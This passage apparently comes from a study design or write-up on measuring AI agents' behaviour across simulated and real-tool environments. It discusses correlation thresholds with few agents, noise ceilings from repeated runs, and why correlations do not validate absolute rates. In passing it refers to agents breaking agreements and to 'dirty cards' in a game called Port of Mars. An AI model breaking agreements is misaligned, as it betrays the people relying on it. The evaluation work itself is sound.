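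The 0.54 correlation could easily be due to chance. With six agents, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to make chance an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level, though the threshold would fall to about 0.45 with 20 agents. If the reported figures held up, the game master's version would predict conduct with real tools better than the coded game does, perhaps because it lets agents try things that a menu of numbers rules out.

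Noise also limits how high the correlation can be. If two runs of the same environment correlate at only 0.8, two environments this noisy would be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.8, even if they measured the same tendency. The study therefore has to run each version at least twice. Otherwise, a low correlation could mean either that the environments measure different tendencies or that their measurements are noisy.

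As with scorers, a high correlation wouldn't show that the rates are right. A simulation in which every agent breaks agreements twice as often as on real machines would be useful for choosing an agent but not for predicting how often it will break them. Port of Mars had this problem on a small scale, since the model ranked the groups correctly on dirty cards but exaggerated the differences between them. The study should therefore report each agent's rates in each environment as well as the correlations.
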